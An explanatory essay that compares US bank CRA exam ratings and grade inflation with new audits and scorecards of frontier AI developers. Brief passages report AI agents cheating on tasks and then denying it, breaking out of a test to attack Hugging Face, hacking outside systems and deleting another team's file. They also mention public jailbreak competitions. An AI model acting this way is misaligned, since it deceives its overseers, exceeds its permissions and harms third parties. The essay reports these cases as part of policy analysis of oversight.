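# Rating inflation and gaming in periodic audits of AI developers

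## How American banks are graded on lending to their communities

A periodic audit is an outside examination of an organisation, repeated on a schedule, that ends in a report or a grade. Lawmakers have begun to impose such audits on the companies that build the most capable AI systems, and the public may come to see some of the results as grades. American banks have faced similar audits for more than four decades. Under the Community Reinvestment Act of 1977 (CRA), federal examiners visit banks every few years and judge how well each one lends to its whole community, including poorer neighbourhoods. They rate each bank Outstanding, Satisfactory, Needs to Improve or Substantial Noncompliance. A bank with either of the two lowest ratings can find it hard to expand.

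Very few banks receive a failing grade. *Banking on a Curve* (Conti-Brown and Feinstein 2023) found that over 96 per cent of banks held one of the top two ratings in 2022. The pass rate was already high in 1988, when Senator William Proxmire, the law's main author, complained at a congressional hearing that regulators seemed to think every lender came from Lake Wobegon, the fictional town whose children are all above average. He asked how so many neighbourhoods could go on failing while so many lenders went on passing. *CRA Grade Inflation* (Thomas 2000) sets his complaint beside the bankers' reply that few banks fail because most of them do the job well. The pass rate is consistent with both explanations, so it cannot show which is right.

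### What the grade is for

Regulators consult a bank's CRA rating when the bank applies to open branches or merge. Members of the public can use the rating to choose a bank that shares their values, and community groups use it to decide which banks to support or oppose. Bankers learn from it whether their own efforts are enough. A graded audit thus informs outsiders who cannot inspect the firm, triggers consequences, and guides the firm itself.

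Conti-Brown and Feinstein argue that all of this depends on variation in the ratings. Identical grades don't help a regulator compare two banks' merger applications, and a bank that is rated "satisfactory" at every exam has little reason to lend more. Thomas quotes a 1992 report in which Senate subcommittee staff made the same complaint, writing that inflated grades "deprive banks of realistic and accurate guidance." But if the threat of a low rating gets every bank to meet a demanding standard, then uniform passing grades show that the threat works, even though they no longer rank the banks.

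### The 1977 law

Congress passed the CRA in response to redlining, the refusal of lenders to make loans in certain neighbourhoods. In the 1930s appraisers for the Home Owners' Loan Corporation, a federal body that refinanced mortgages, rated the creditworthiness of neighbourhoods in more than 200 cities and coloured the lowest-rated ones red on their maps. *Revisiting the Community Reinvestment Act* (Mullin 2022), a Federal Reserve Bank of Richmond article, quotes appraisers who treated the arrival of Black, Jewish or Asian families as a mark against an area. Historians disagree about how much the maps influenced lending and how much they recorded what private lenders already did. Either way, families in those areas struggled to get mortgages, and so to build wealth through home ownership.

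By 1977 Congress had banned discrimination in housing and lending and had ordered banks to disclose data on their mortgage applicants, which Proxmire used to argue that redlining persisted. With the CRA, Congress went further and declared that banks have a "continuing and affirmative" duty to help meet credit needs where they are chartered, as far as safe and sound banking allows. It told regulators to assess each bank's record and to consider that record when the bank applied for a new deposit facility. The duty extends to low- and moderate-income (LMI) neighbourhoods and borrowers, those below 80 per cent of the area's median family income. Congress set no quota and did not define how much lending meets a community's needs, so regulators have had to work that out in their own rules.

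Supporters of the law also argue that it helps with an economic problem by getting lenders to move together. A lender that pays to learn about a poor neighbourhood's housing market cannot stop competitors from using what it learns, so each lender has an incentive to wait for another to go first. Ben Bernanke, the former chair of the Federal Reserve, described this as a "first-mover" problem. Critics reply that competitive lenders would make any profitable loan without the law. Diego Zuluaga pointed out in a 2019 essay for the Cato Institute that the largest non-bank lenders, which the CRA does not cover, made a higher share of their mortgages to LMI borrowers in 2017 than the largest banks did. If the critics are right, many banks could earn a Satisfactory rating for lending they would have done anyway.

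### Who examines, and under which rules

The Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC) examines national banks and federal savings associations. The Federal Reserve examines state-chartered banks that have joined the Federal Reserve System, and the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC) examines state-chartered banks that have not.

At the end of 2026 all three agencies apply, in substance, the regulations they wrote in 1995, because a federal court in Texas blocked their 2023 replacement before it took effect. The law firm Mayer Brown (2026) describes the rules in use as those in force on 29 March 2024, the day of the court's order. In July 2026 the Federal Reserve told an appeals court that it was close to finishing its own rulemaking, according to the law firm Orrick's *OCC and FDIC move to exit CRA appeal* (2026). A year earlier it had proposed, with the other agencies, to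 withdraw the 2023 rule and restore the older framework. On 31 July the OCC and the FDIC instead proposed to keep the 1995 framework and amend it for the banks they supervise.

The FDIC and OCC set a deadline of 13 October for comments on their proposal, which runs to more than 400 pages. In September, Sanneh (2026) reported in *House Dems seek extended comment period on Trump CRA rewrite* that Democrats on the House Financial Services Committee wanted more time. The change with the widest reach would raise the asset threshold above which a bank faces the full set of tests from $1.649 billion to $10 billion, according to Orrick's *FDIC, OCC propose CRA reforms following vacatur motion on 2023 rule* (2026). Many more banks would then qualify for a simpler exam.

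### When the exam comes

Examiners long visited roughly every three years, but the gap now depends heavily on a bank's size. The FDIC lengthened its schedule in November 2025. *FDIC Announces Lengthened Exam Cycle Times, Including Community Reinvestment Act Evaluations* (Flynn, 2025) reports that the longest cycles, which apply to banks that raise no regulatory concern, are 66 to 78 months for those with less than $350 million in assets and 54 to 66 months for those with between $350 million and $3 billion. Larger banks stay on a cycle of 24 to 36 months, according to *FDIC CRA exams will occur less frequently for most banks* (2025) from the ICBA, a bankers' trade group.

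The interval between a bank's examinations depends on its last ratings as well as its assets, according to *Examination and Visitation Frequency*, a chapter of the FDIC's examination manual. In a November 2025 revision of the manual, the FDIC warns banks with low ratings to expect more frequent supervisory activity.

Each federal banking agency must publish the list of banks due for a Community Reinvestment Act exam at least 30 days before the quarter begins. In 2025 the FDIC issued its lists for the third and fourth quarters together, which gave banks due in the fourth quarter about three months more notice than the minimum.

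Examiners judge a bank's conduct over a review period before their visit, usually the full calendar years since the previous exam, for which they have complete loan data. Banks above the small-bank threshold report each year's small-business and small-farm loans by 1 March of the following year.

### What examiners measure

Until the mid-1990s, examiners weighed twelve "assessment factors", including a bank's services at its offices and its part in local development projects. Bankers, community groups and regulators found the method subjective, according to Thomas. President Clinton called for reform in 1993, and in April 1995 the agencies announced new rules that put more weight on measured performance.

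Each bank draws its own assessment area, the territory in which examiners judge its lending. The area must include the places where the bank has its main office, branches and deposit-taking cash machines, along with surrounding areas where it makes a substantial portion of its loans. The bank may leave out part of a county that it could not reasonably serve, for instance because of a river or mountain, but it may not arbitrarily exclude low- and moderate-income neighbourhoods. Examiners check that the area meets these rules and ask about odd boundaries, but they do not otherwise score how the bank drew it, according to staff guidance in the Federal Reserve's *Interagency Questions and Answers Regarding Community Reinvestment*.

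Examiners give a large bank three tests. On the lending test, they assess whether the bank lends enough in its assessment area, relative to its deposits and its lending elsewhere, and whether enough of its loans go to low- and moderate-income (LMI) neighbourhoods and to LMI borrowers wherever they live. They also count community development loans, such as finance for affordable housing. The investment test covers the bank's investments in, and grants to, similar projects. The service test covers where the bank has opened and closed branches and how its staff help community organisations, for example by sitting on their boards. On all three tests, examiners allow for "performance context", meaning the local economy, the bank's condition, and the opportunities it had.

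Smaller banks face fewer tests. Examiners grade those with under $412 million in assets mainly on lending. They look at how much of its deposits a bank lends out, how much of that lending stays in its assessment area, and which borrowers and neighbourhoods receive it. They also check how the bank dealt with written complaints. Banks with between $412 million and $1.649 billion in assets take this lending test and a single community development test. A bank of any size can instead ask its regulator to approve a strategic plan, with measurable goals that the bank sets after taking public comment. Examiners then grade the bank against that plan.

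The 1995 rules gave examiners numbers to consider but defined the ratings in words. The Atlanta Fed, one of the Federal Reserve's regional banks, publishes a table of what each rating means for a large bank. An Outstanding lender has an "excellent" distribution of loans across neighbourhoods and incomes, a Satisfactory one has a "good or adequate" distribution, and one that Needs to Improve has a "poor" one. The table gives no percentage that separates adequate from poor.

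### From scores to a rating

Examiners give a large bank one of five scores on each of the three tests, with Satisfactory split into a high and a low grade. They convert the scores to points using a fixed table, in which the lending test counts for half the total.

| Test | Outstanding | High Satisfactory | Low Satisfactory | Needs to Improve | Substantial Noncompliance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
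| Lending | 12 | 9 | 6 | 3 | 0 |
| Investment | 6 | 4 | 3 | 1 | 0 |
| Service | 6 | 4 | 3 | 1 | 0 |

A bank with a total of 20 or more points is rated Outstanding overall. Totals from 11 to 19 mean Satisfactory, totals from 5 to 10 mean Needs to Improve, and anything lower means Substantial Noncompliance. To protect the weight of lending, the total is capped at three times the lending score. For example, a bank rated Needs to Improve on lending but Outstanding on investment and service earns 15 points, which would be Satisfactory, but the cap cuts its total to 9, so it is rated Needs to Improve overall. A bank rated Outstanding on lending earns 12 points from that test alone, so it is still rated Satisfactory if it scores zero on the other two.

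Of the 125 possible combinations of scores, 62 lead to one of the top two ratings, so the conversion table cannot be the reason nearly every large bank passes. The reason must lie in the scores examiners gave or in the conduct they were scoring. The table does discard information, since a bank that barely passes with 11 points receives the same rating as a bank one point short of Outstanding. Examiners can also lower a bank's rating if they find evidence of discriminatory or otherwise illegal lending.

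### Publication and price

During the system's first decade, the public saw only aggregate figures. Congress changed this in 1989, and since 1 July 1990 the agencies have published each bank's rating and a written evaluation. According to Thomas, this was the first time any American bank's rating or examination finding became public. The evaluation contains the rating, a description of the bank and its community, the examiners' conclusions, and the facts and data behind them, according to the Federal Reserve's *Evaluating a Bank's CRA Performance*. A bank with branches in several states also gets a rating for each state. Every bank must keep a public file on its CRA performance, give a copy to anyone who asks, and post a notice about the CRA in its branches.

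A low rating hurts a bank mainly when it wants to expand. When a bank applies to open or move a branch, merge, or buy another bank's assets, the regulator must consider its CRA record and may refuse the application or attach conditions because of it. The agencies' staff call the exam an "often controlling" factor in judging that record. Outsiders can file comments on the application and cite the bank's published evaluation. The bank may commit to fixing specific weaknesses, but in general it cannot use such commitments to overcome a seriously deficient performance. Since 1999, federal law has also barred a financial holding company, a group that combines banking with other financial business, from starting new financial activities while one of its banks has a low rating. Thomas concludes that a low rating "effectively shuts down" expansion. A bank with no plans to expand faces smaller consequences,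 largely bad publicity and more frequent exams.

### One bank, from notice to rating

Alder County Bank is a hypothetical state-chartered bank outside the Federal Reserve System, with $4 billion in assets and offices in a single metropolitan area. The FDIC examines banks of its size every 24 to 36 months. Its last exam was in the spring of 2024, so its managers expect the next between the spring of 2026 and the spring of 2027. By 1 September 2026, they see it on the list of banks to be examined in the fourth quarter.

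The examiners begin with the bank's map of its assessment area, which leaves out the eastern end of one county, including several low- and moderate-income neighbourhoods. The bank says a river separates these neighbourhoods from its nearest branch. The examiners find that it makes many loans in wealthier suburbs across the same river, and the bank agrees to redraw the boundary.

The examiners then look at the bank's mortgages and small-business loans from 2024 and 2025. About 38 per cent of families in the area have low or moderate incomes. Alder County made 24 per cent of its mortgages to such borrowers, and competing lenders made 27 per cent. The examiners take into account that house prices have risen quickly and call the record "adequate". They rate lending Low Satisfactory, which is worth 6 points. The bank has bought a large amount of the state housing authority's bonds, so it gets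 an Outstanding on investment, worth another 6 points. It closed a branch in a moderate-income neighbourhood but has another close by, and the examiners rate service Low Satisfactory, worth 3 points. The total of 15 points gives the bank an overall rating of Satisfactory.

The rating depends on one adjective. If the examiners had called the same lending "poor", they would have scored it as Needs to Improve. The bank's total would have been 12 points, reduced to 9 by the cap, and it would have received a low rating. The FDIC publishes the evaluation a few months later. When Alder County applies to buy a smaller rival the following year, a community group cites the 24 per cent figure in its objection. The regulator has a Satisfactory rating on file and approves the purchase.

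A rating like this one can fail in five ways. Grade compression occurs when nearly all of Alder County's competitors are rated Satisfactory too, whether or not they deserve it, so the rating hardly distinguishes one bank from another. Rating inflation occurs when examiners call a poor record "adequate". Strategic timing occurs when a bank lends more as the exam approaches and less afterwards. Measure gaming means raising a number that examiners count without bringing new credit to anyone, for instance by buying loans that another lender has already made to poorer borrowers. Examiner capture occurs when examiners come to serve the bank's interests, whether because of money, careers, dependence or familiarity.

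## How AI developers are audited, and how this differs from bank exams

No mandatory audit yet gives a grade like Alder County Bank's Satisfactory to a frontier developer, a company that trains AI models at or near the limit of current capability. Illinois has passed a law that will require annual outside audits of the largest developers from 2028, but the auditors will not give ratings. The existing grades come from private organisations, which have no legal powers and see mostly what the companies choose to show them.

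### The Illinois audit

Illinois Governor JB Pritzker signed Senate Bill 315 on 6 July 2026, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Illinois Governor signed Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act (SB 315)*. Under the law, large developers must file a disclosure statement with the state from 1 January 2027, and the duties that auditors will check begin a year later, as the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) explains.

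The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* applies to companies that train a "frontier model", meaning a general-purpose model whose training took more than 10²⁶ arithmetic operations. The count includes any further training that a developer adds to an existing model. The act requires an auditor only for a "large frontier developer", a company that, together with its affiliates, had more than $500 million in revenue in the previous calendar year. A smaller company that trains a frontier model must still publish a report when it releases the model and tell the state about serious incidents.

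The law is concerned with catastrophic risk, which it defines as the risk that a model will contribute materially to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion of property damage, in a single incident. The model must do so by giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, by carrying out a cyberattack or a serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or by escaping the control of its developer or user. The definition does not cover a chatbot that gives millions of people slightly bad medical advice.

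From 2028 each large developer must write, publish and follow a safety framework, a document that states how it assesses and limits these risks. The Act lists ten subjects the framework must cover, including the thresholds at which a model's abilities become dangerous, the safeguards that apply above them, the protection of unreleased models against theft, and the risks of using models inside the company. The developer chooses the thresholds itself. It must review the framework every year and publish any material change, with a justification, within 30 days. When it releases a model, it must also summarise its risk assessments and state to what extent outside evaluators took part.

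Each year the developer must hire an independent third party, with access to technical expertise in frontier-model safety, to audit its compliance with these duties. The developer picks and pays the auditor, but neither may have a financial interest in the other, and the fee may not depend on the result. A company that newly qualifies as large has 90 days before the audit requirement applies. The Act sets no review period and no deadline for the auditor to finish, so the first reports could appear well after January 2028.

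Auditors must state whether the developer has "substantially complied", describe and explain any material deviations, and recommend improvements. They must also assess the company's internal controls in detail, including whether it has given senior staff the responsibility and the power to carry out the framework. The report names the people who worked on it, discloses their conflicts of interest, describes the method and the kind of information they reviewed, and is signed by the lead auditor. The requirements don't include a score or an opinion on whether the company's models are safe.

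The auditor is entitled to all "materials reasonably necessary" for the work, including unredacted versions of everything the developer has published under the Act. The developer may impose security rules, such as forbidding the auditor to copy documents or take notes, or requiring the auditor to read documents on the developer's premises. The Act doesn't mention staff interviews or model tests, so an auditor who wants them will have to argue that they count as "materials".

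Within 30 days of receiving the report, the developer must post a high-level summary and a copy on its website. It may first redact whatever it needs to in order to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security, but it must explain in general terms what it removed and why. It must send the same redacted copy to the Attorney General and the state's emergency management agency. Even if those officials ask to see the report, the Act entitles them only to a redacted version. A separate clause exempts unredacted reports held by the state from freedom-of-information requests, which suggests that legislators expected officials to obtain some in other ways. The developer must keep the full version for as long as it deploys a frontier model and for five years afterward.

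Fines depend on severity, up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one. For the smallest company that needs an audit, with revenue just over $500 million, the maximum first fine is 0.2 per cent of a year's revenue. Only the Attorney General can sue, on grounds that include failing to arrange an audit, making materially false statements about catastrophic risk, and breaking one's own framework. The Act does not make a bad audit report a violation in itself, and it gives no official the power to hold back a model because of one.

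Larkmoor, a hypothetical developer with $4 billion in revenue, released four frontier models in 2028. Its framework commits it to test every model for help with biological weapons before release. The auditor reads the test logs in a locked room at Larkmoor's offices and finds that staff tested one of the four models nine days after its release. The auditor writes that Larkmoor substantially complied, describes the late tests as a material deviation, and recommends that a named executive approve each release. Larkmoor publishes the summary and the redacted report. The Attorney General could still sue, because Larkmoor broke its framework regardless of the auditor's conclusion. Another auditor might have decided that one model in four was too many and refused to write "substantially complied". The Act does not define the phrase, so Larkmoor's result depends on how the auditor interprets it,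 much as Alder County's rating depended on the interpretation of "adequate".

### California, New York, Europe and Congress

The Daily Herald, a suburban Chicago newspaper, described the Illinois law as similar in most ways to those of New York and California. The audit is the main thing Illinois added. The law firm Davis Wright Tremaine argues that the three laws together amount to a national standard in practice, because developers will offer their models in all three states.

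California's SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, has been in force since January 2026 and uses the same thresholds for computing power and revenue. Large developers must publish a framework, summarise their risk assessments when they release a model, and report critical safety incidents within 15 days, compared with 72 hours in Illinois. The framework must describe how the company uses outside parties to assess risk, but a company that makes little use of them can comply by saying so. An earlier Californian bill, SB 1047, would have required annual third-party audits from 2026, but Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it in 2024.

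New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act takes effect on 1 January 2027, the same day as the first part of the Illinois law. Developers with more than $500 million in revenue will have to report incidents within 72 hours and publish frameworks, and a first violation can cost them up to $1 million, according to *New York RAISE Act*, a November 2026 article by the payments news site The Paypers. The law also sets up an office inside the state's Department of Financial Services to oversee developers. That department already examines state-chartered banks under New York's community reinvestment law and rates them on a four-step scale, but the RAISE Act does not require it to examine and rate AI companies in the same way.

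The European Union relies on outside evaluators of models rather than auditors of companies. Its AI Act places extra duties on providers of general-purpose models that pose "systemic risk", and the 2025 Code of Practice sets out one way to meet them. Companies that sign the code's safety and security chapter agree to have qualified independent evaluators test such a model, as well as testing it themselves. They can skip the independent tests if the model is about as safe as one that has already been through the process, or if they searched early for suitable evaluators and found none. The company reports the results to the European AI Office and publishes a summary only where this is necessary to assess or reduce the risk. Signing is voluntary, and Meta declined, but companies that do not sign must show compliance another way. Fines for providers of general-purpose models can reach 3 per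 cent of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. For a large company, this is far more than any of the American states can impose.

Congress has not required AI developers to be audited. The Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act, a bill that Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal introduced in September 2025, would be closer to bank supervision than anything the states have passed. It would set up a testing programme in the Department of Energy and require companies to take part before deploying an advanced system, with fines of at least $1 million a day for violations. The bill lapses if Congress does not pass it before the current session ends in January 2027. If federal rules come to require equivalent incident reports and independent audits, Illinois may designate them, and a developer that meets them will count as complying with the Illinois law to that extent.

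### Tests that developers agree to

Until 2028, outside examination of AI developers in the United States requires their consent. Government institutes do some of it. The UK AI Security Institute tests models before and after release, and the American Center for AI Standards and Innovation has agreements with several developers. In July 2026, *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated* (Constantin, 2026) reported that the British institute had tested five frontier models for cheating on cybersecurity tasks. All five cheated, and most did not admit it when asked. The institute was able to publish an unflattering result about every company in its sample, which is some evidence that voluntary testing can be tough. However, this test measured how models behaved on a set of tasks, which does not show whether the companies keep their own safety commitments.

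Private evaluators do the rest, including METR, a non-profit that measures what AI models can do on their own. Companies have also begun to call on such groups after something goes wrong. In July 2026 OpenAI's agents broke out of a cybersecurity test and attacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, and METR published an independent investigation the following month. According to the commentary *Anthropic Has Some Alignment Problems*, Anthropic then planned to have METR review incidents at Anthropic, including three in which a Claude model began hacking outside systems during a test. Such reviews resemble accident investigations more than bank exams, since they follow an event and the company can't predict the next one from a schedule.

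Most outside assessors still work from public information and public products (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, *Frontier AI Auditing*, 2026). Developers that grant deeper access usually do so under individual contracts whose terms the public rarely sees, and they can influence when the assessment happens, what it covers and what is published. Readers of a published assessment therefore cannot tell whether the company kept another one private. A bank cannot withhold an evaluation, because the examiners' agency publishes all of them.

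### Levels of assurance

Two auditors can reach the same conclusion about a company after doing very different amounts of work. Brundage and colleagues therefore propose four AI Assurance Levels (AALs), which indicate how much confidence an audit's findings deserve. At the lower levels, auditors rely heavily on what the company tells them and can draw conclusions mainly about a particular system. At the higher levels, they take less on trust and examine more of the organisation, including how it makes safety decisions and uses models internally.

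AAL-1 corresponds to the best of current practice, and the paper recommends it as a baseline for frontier AI. For the most advanced developers, it recommends AAL-2 as a near-term goal, in which auditors see more confidential information, rely less on the company's statements and look more broadly at risks across the company. AAL-3 and AAL-4 are not yet technically or organisationally feasible. At AAL-4, an auditor could rule out material deception by the company. Several of the 48 authors work for organisations that test AI models, so they have practical knowledge of the limits of audits and a stake in demand for deeper ones.

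The levels grade the audit, not the developer's conduct. A clean result at a higher level deserves more trust because the auditor has looked more closely. But an auditor working at AAL-2 could conclude that a developer's safeguards were poor, while another working at AAL-1 reported no problems at a worse company. A developer that advertised "AAL-2" as a mark of safety would therefore be misusing the scale.

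An Illinois auditor need not state any such level. Auditors will have access to confidential documents and will review internal controls, which goes beyond most current assessments, but the depth of an audit will depend largely on how auditors interpret "reasonably necessary" and how strictly developers apply their security rules. One report that concludes "substantially complied" could rest on two months of interviews, and another with the same conclusion on a week of reading. The required description of the method will help a careful reader tell them apart, unless it is redacted.

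A CRA evaluation, by contrast, rates the bank but has no label for the examiners' confidence. The missing label matters less for banks than it would for AI developers, because bank examiners use common procedures and largely the same kinds of loan data everywhere, while AI auditors don't yet have a settled routine.

### Public scorecards

The best-known outside grades of AI developers come from the *AI Safety Index* (2026) of the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns to reduce extreme risks from technology. For the newest edition, published in July, the institute's staff collected evidence on nine companies up to 3 June 2026, using a survey of the companies and public documents such as research papers and the reports that accompany new models. They sorted the evidence into 37 indicators in six domains. Seven experts then gave each company a letter grade in each domain, judging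 it against absolute standards and weighing the indicators as they saw fit. The published score is the average of their grades on the American scale, from 4 points for an A to 0 for an F. The institute keeps each expert's grades confidential.

The table sets the July grades beside those in the previous edition, the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2025), published in December.

| Company | December 2025 | July 2026 |
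|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | C+ (2.67) | C+ (2.66) |
| OpenAI | C+ (2.31) | C (2.28) |
| Google DeepMind | C (2.08) | C (2.01) |
| Meta | D (1.10) | D+ (1.32) |
| Z.ai | D (1.12) | D- (0.88) |
| Alibaba Cloud | D- (0.98) | D- (0.87) |
| xAI | D (1.17) | F (0.65) |
| DeepSeek | D (1.02) | F (0.47) |
| Mistral | not graded | F (0.33) |

These grades are much worse than those of American banks. No company has an A or a B overall, three of the nine fail, and seven of the eight graded in both editions scored lower in the second. Companies did worst on existential safety, which covers their plans for keeping control of much more capable AI. The Future of Life Institute gave six Fs in that domain and no grade above D+. Anthropic's B+ for information sharing was the best grade in any domain. Reviewers criticised Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta for weakening or dropping earlier pledges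 to pause development on their own if their models approached dangerous limits. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) presented this as a sign that voluntary safety commitments were eroding before governments had a durable replacement.

Small differences in letter grades deserve little weight. OpenAI dropped from C+ to C because its average fell by 0.03 points, while Google DeepMind's average fell by more than twice as much and its grade stayed at C. If all seven experts graded every domain and the domains counted equally, one expert changing one domain grade by a full letter would move a company's average by 0.02 points. The editions also differ slightly, since the July index has two more indicators for current harms than the December one.

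The low grades may partly reflect the available evidence and the panel's membership. Ten of the 37 indicators concern information sharing, and the panel mostly had to rely on public evidence in the other domains too, so a company that keeps quiet about good practices can get the same score as one that has none. The panel also includes people who have long warned about the industry's course. In the same publication, one of them, the computer scientist Stuart Russell, accused the companies of planning to release systems even when they are demonstrably unsafe. A company with a D can plausibly say that it faced strict graders, though that does not make the grades wrong. Few banks could say the same of CRA examiners.

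On 1 December 2026 the security company Gray Swan launched the *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, a scorecard that measures models but does not grade the companies behind them. Its 17 benchmarks cover, among other things, how easily people can get a model to help with biological or chemical weapons. The benchmark that attracted the most attention measures how often AI agents cheat on ordinary tasks. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) describes a scenario in which an agent had to free up storage space and did so by deleting a large file that another team was still using. Gray Swan tested 20 models on 25 scenarios, repeating each variant five times.

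OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cheated least, in 0.8 per cent of runs. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Opus 5.5 both cheated in 4.1 per cent, xAI's Grok 4.7 in 50.9 per cent and Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash in 62.8 per cent. Among Google's newer Gemini 4 models the lowest rate was 8.0 per cent, so a single grade for Google would have hidden most of what the test found. The ranking also changes with the hazard. Google's newest models were among the strongest at resisting malicious instructions hidden in the material an agent reads.

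Because each model goes through a limited number of runs, the rates are uncertain. Faisal gives a plausible range of 1.2 to 7.8 per cent for Opus 5.5, which is narrow enough to separate it from Grok 4.7 but too wide to settle its rank among the better models. Gray Swan pays for the public tests itself and has a written conflict-of-interest policy, but it also sells private evaluations to AI developers. It keeps its test questions secret so that they do not end up in training data, which means that outsiders have to trust its judgement about what counts as cheating.

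### Bank exams and AI audits compared

The table compares bank exams with the Illinois audit, since it is the nearest equivalent that any law requires.

| | CRA exams | Illinois audits of AI developers |
|---|---|---|
| Number of firms | More than 4,000 banks | Perhaps a dozen |
| Who examines | Federal employees | Private auditors hired by the developer |
| What they can count | Loans, investments, branches | Documents, tests carried out, incidents |
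| How often | Every two to six and a half years | Every year from 2028 |
| Record of outcomes | Decades of loan data | Almost none for catastrophic harm |
| What the public gets | A rating and a full evaluation | A summary and a redacted report |
| Cost of a bad result | Trouble opening branches or merging | Bad publicity, and a fine if the state sues |

The small number of AI developers weakens the analogy with bank exams more than any other difference. Regulators, depositors and community groups need ratings to sort banks because they cannot read thousands of evaluations, but an official or journalist can read a dozen audit reports in full. The share of firms that pass is also much less informative for AI developers than for banks. If eleven of twelve developers comply, the auditors might be lenient or it might have been a good year, and there are too few companies to tell which from the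 proportion. Illinois will publish a list of the large developers that have filed disclosure statements, which will settle how many there are.

A low CRA rating can stop a merger, so a bank has a strong reason to press for a better one, and its examiners know how a low rating will affect the bank. By contrast, an Illinois auditor's report cannot block the release of a model. Developers therefore have less at stake, which should reduce the pressure on auditors to be lenient but also reduces the pressure on developers to behave well. If legislators later tie permission to release a model to the outcome of an audit, as they tied bank expansion to the CRA record, both pressures will rise.

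Outsiders can check an AI audit more easily than a bank exam. Only a bank's regulator can examine its loan files and give it a CRA rating, but anyone with an account can test a model once a company has released it. Since September 2024, Gray Swan has run public competitions in which people talk with models and try to make them break their rules, and it has collected 8.5 million such conversations on 147 models. If an auditor reported that a company's safeguards worked and thousands of people then got past them, readers of the report would find out quickly. Outsiders can't run this check on models that a company uses only internally, or on the way it makes decisions.

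Other differences leave AI audits more exposed to the failures seen in banking. CRA examiners also use judgement, but they have loans to count. The Illinois auditor has to decide whether a company substantially followed a document that the company wrote, about events that have mostly never happened. This leaves more room for judgement, including generous judgements that nobody can show to be wrong. The developer also chooses and pays the auditor, which adds to the problem.

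An audit of an AI developer also goes out of date much faster than a bank exam. A bank's record over three years gives some indication of its lending in the fourth. Between 10 and 18 November 2026, Gray Swan added reports on five new models, three from Google and two from OpenAI. An annual audit of either company could be finished just before such a run of releases. Brundage and colleagues warn that a conclusion can become misleading within days or weeks, and propose that findings lapse automatically when their assumptions no longer hold. They would review slow-moving matters such as governance periodically, add reviews after major releases or incidents, and run continuous automated monitoring. In Illinois the audit remains annual, although developers must also send the state summaries of their risk assessments for internal use every three months, unless they agree on another schedule.

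The main weakness of AI audits is the lack of outcomes to check them against. Researchers can compare a bank's rating with the loans it made, year by year. A developer's audit concerns harms on a scale that few if any models have yet caused, so one would expect a year without catastrophe whether the audit was lax or strict. Smaller incidents could be used instead, but the Illinois definition of a reportable incident leaves many of them out. Most of its categories require death, injury or catastrophic harm. A model that deceives its developer to get round its controls also counts, but only if it does so outside a test designed to elicit that behaviour and in a way that shows materially increased catastrophic risk. The attack on Hugging Face began in a cybersecurity test and killed nobody, and a lawyer could argue either side of whether it would qualify. When the state begins to publish annual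 reports on incidents in 2029, it will combine and anonymise the figures, so readers will not be able to compare a company's incidents with its audit.

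## When nearly everyone gets the same grade

Grades can be accurate without distinguishing between recipients, and inflated grades can still distinguish between them well. Critics of the CRA often treat grade compression and rating inflation as the same problem because both lead to many passes.

Suppose a flying school admits only experienced pilots, and all thirty earn top marks on the final flight test. The marks are accurate, but an airline can't use them to pick the best five. Now suppose a teacher reads thirty essays, of which ten deserve a B, ten a C and ten a D, and gives each one a grade one step too high. The grades still put the essays in the right order, and a reader who knows the teacher's habit can lower each grade by one step to get the right one.

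Inflation tends to compress grades because scales have a top. If the class had also included ten essays worth an A, both those and the B essays would have received an A. The CRA scale has only one step above Satisfactory, so a generous examiner soon reaches the top. Graders can also compress grades towards the middle by avoiding any that somebody might dispute.

### Four decades of ratings

Conti-Brown and Feinstein used a database of 78,642 CRA exams from 1990 to 2021, kept by the Federal Financial Institutions Examination Council, a joint body of the bank regulators. The Federal Reserve's records start only in 1995. Examiners rated 82 per cent of the exams Satisfactory, 14 per cent Outstanding, 3 per cent Needs to Improve and 0.55 per cent Substantial Noncompliance. The two lowest ratings together made up about 3.5 per cent, and their share fell from 7.6 per cent in the mid-1990s to 0.5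 per cent in the first half of 2021. The agencies differ somewhat in strictness, but Satisfactory is by far the most common rating at all of them.

The series starts when low ratings were near a peak. Thomas gives totals for the 1980s, when individual banks' ratings were not public. Low ratings ran between 1.6 and 2.6 per cent from 1982 to 1987, then rose to 3.8 per cent in 1988, 10.3 per cent in 1989 and more than 11 per cent in 1990 and 1991. By 2000 they had dropped below 2 per cent again.

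Thomas links the rise in low ratings to publication, which looked likely in 1988 and became law in 1989. Low ratings had already passed 10 per cent before the first bank's rating appeared in July 1990, so if publication was the cause, examiners became stricter in anticipation of it. They were also under pressure from Congress, where Proxmire had just attacked them in a public hearing. The savings and loan industry was collapsing too, and in 1990 almost a quarter of the ratings from the Office of Thrift Supervision, which examined savings institutions until 2011, were low. According to the Congressional Research Service's *The Effectiveness of the Community Reinvestment Act* (2019), the 1989 law that required publication also introduced the present scale of four ratings.

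Even so, banks' lending is unlikely to have become several times worse between 1987 and 1989, and examiners were judging conduct from earlier years. Most of the jump probably came from a change in examiners' standards or in which banks they visited. Examiners who felt watched could fail banks they had previously passed. This does not establish which standard was right. Thomas points out that critics who treat any rise in failures as proof of earlier inflation assume they already know the correct distribution of ratings.

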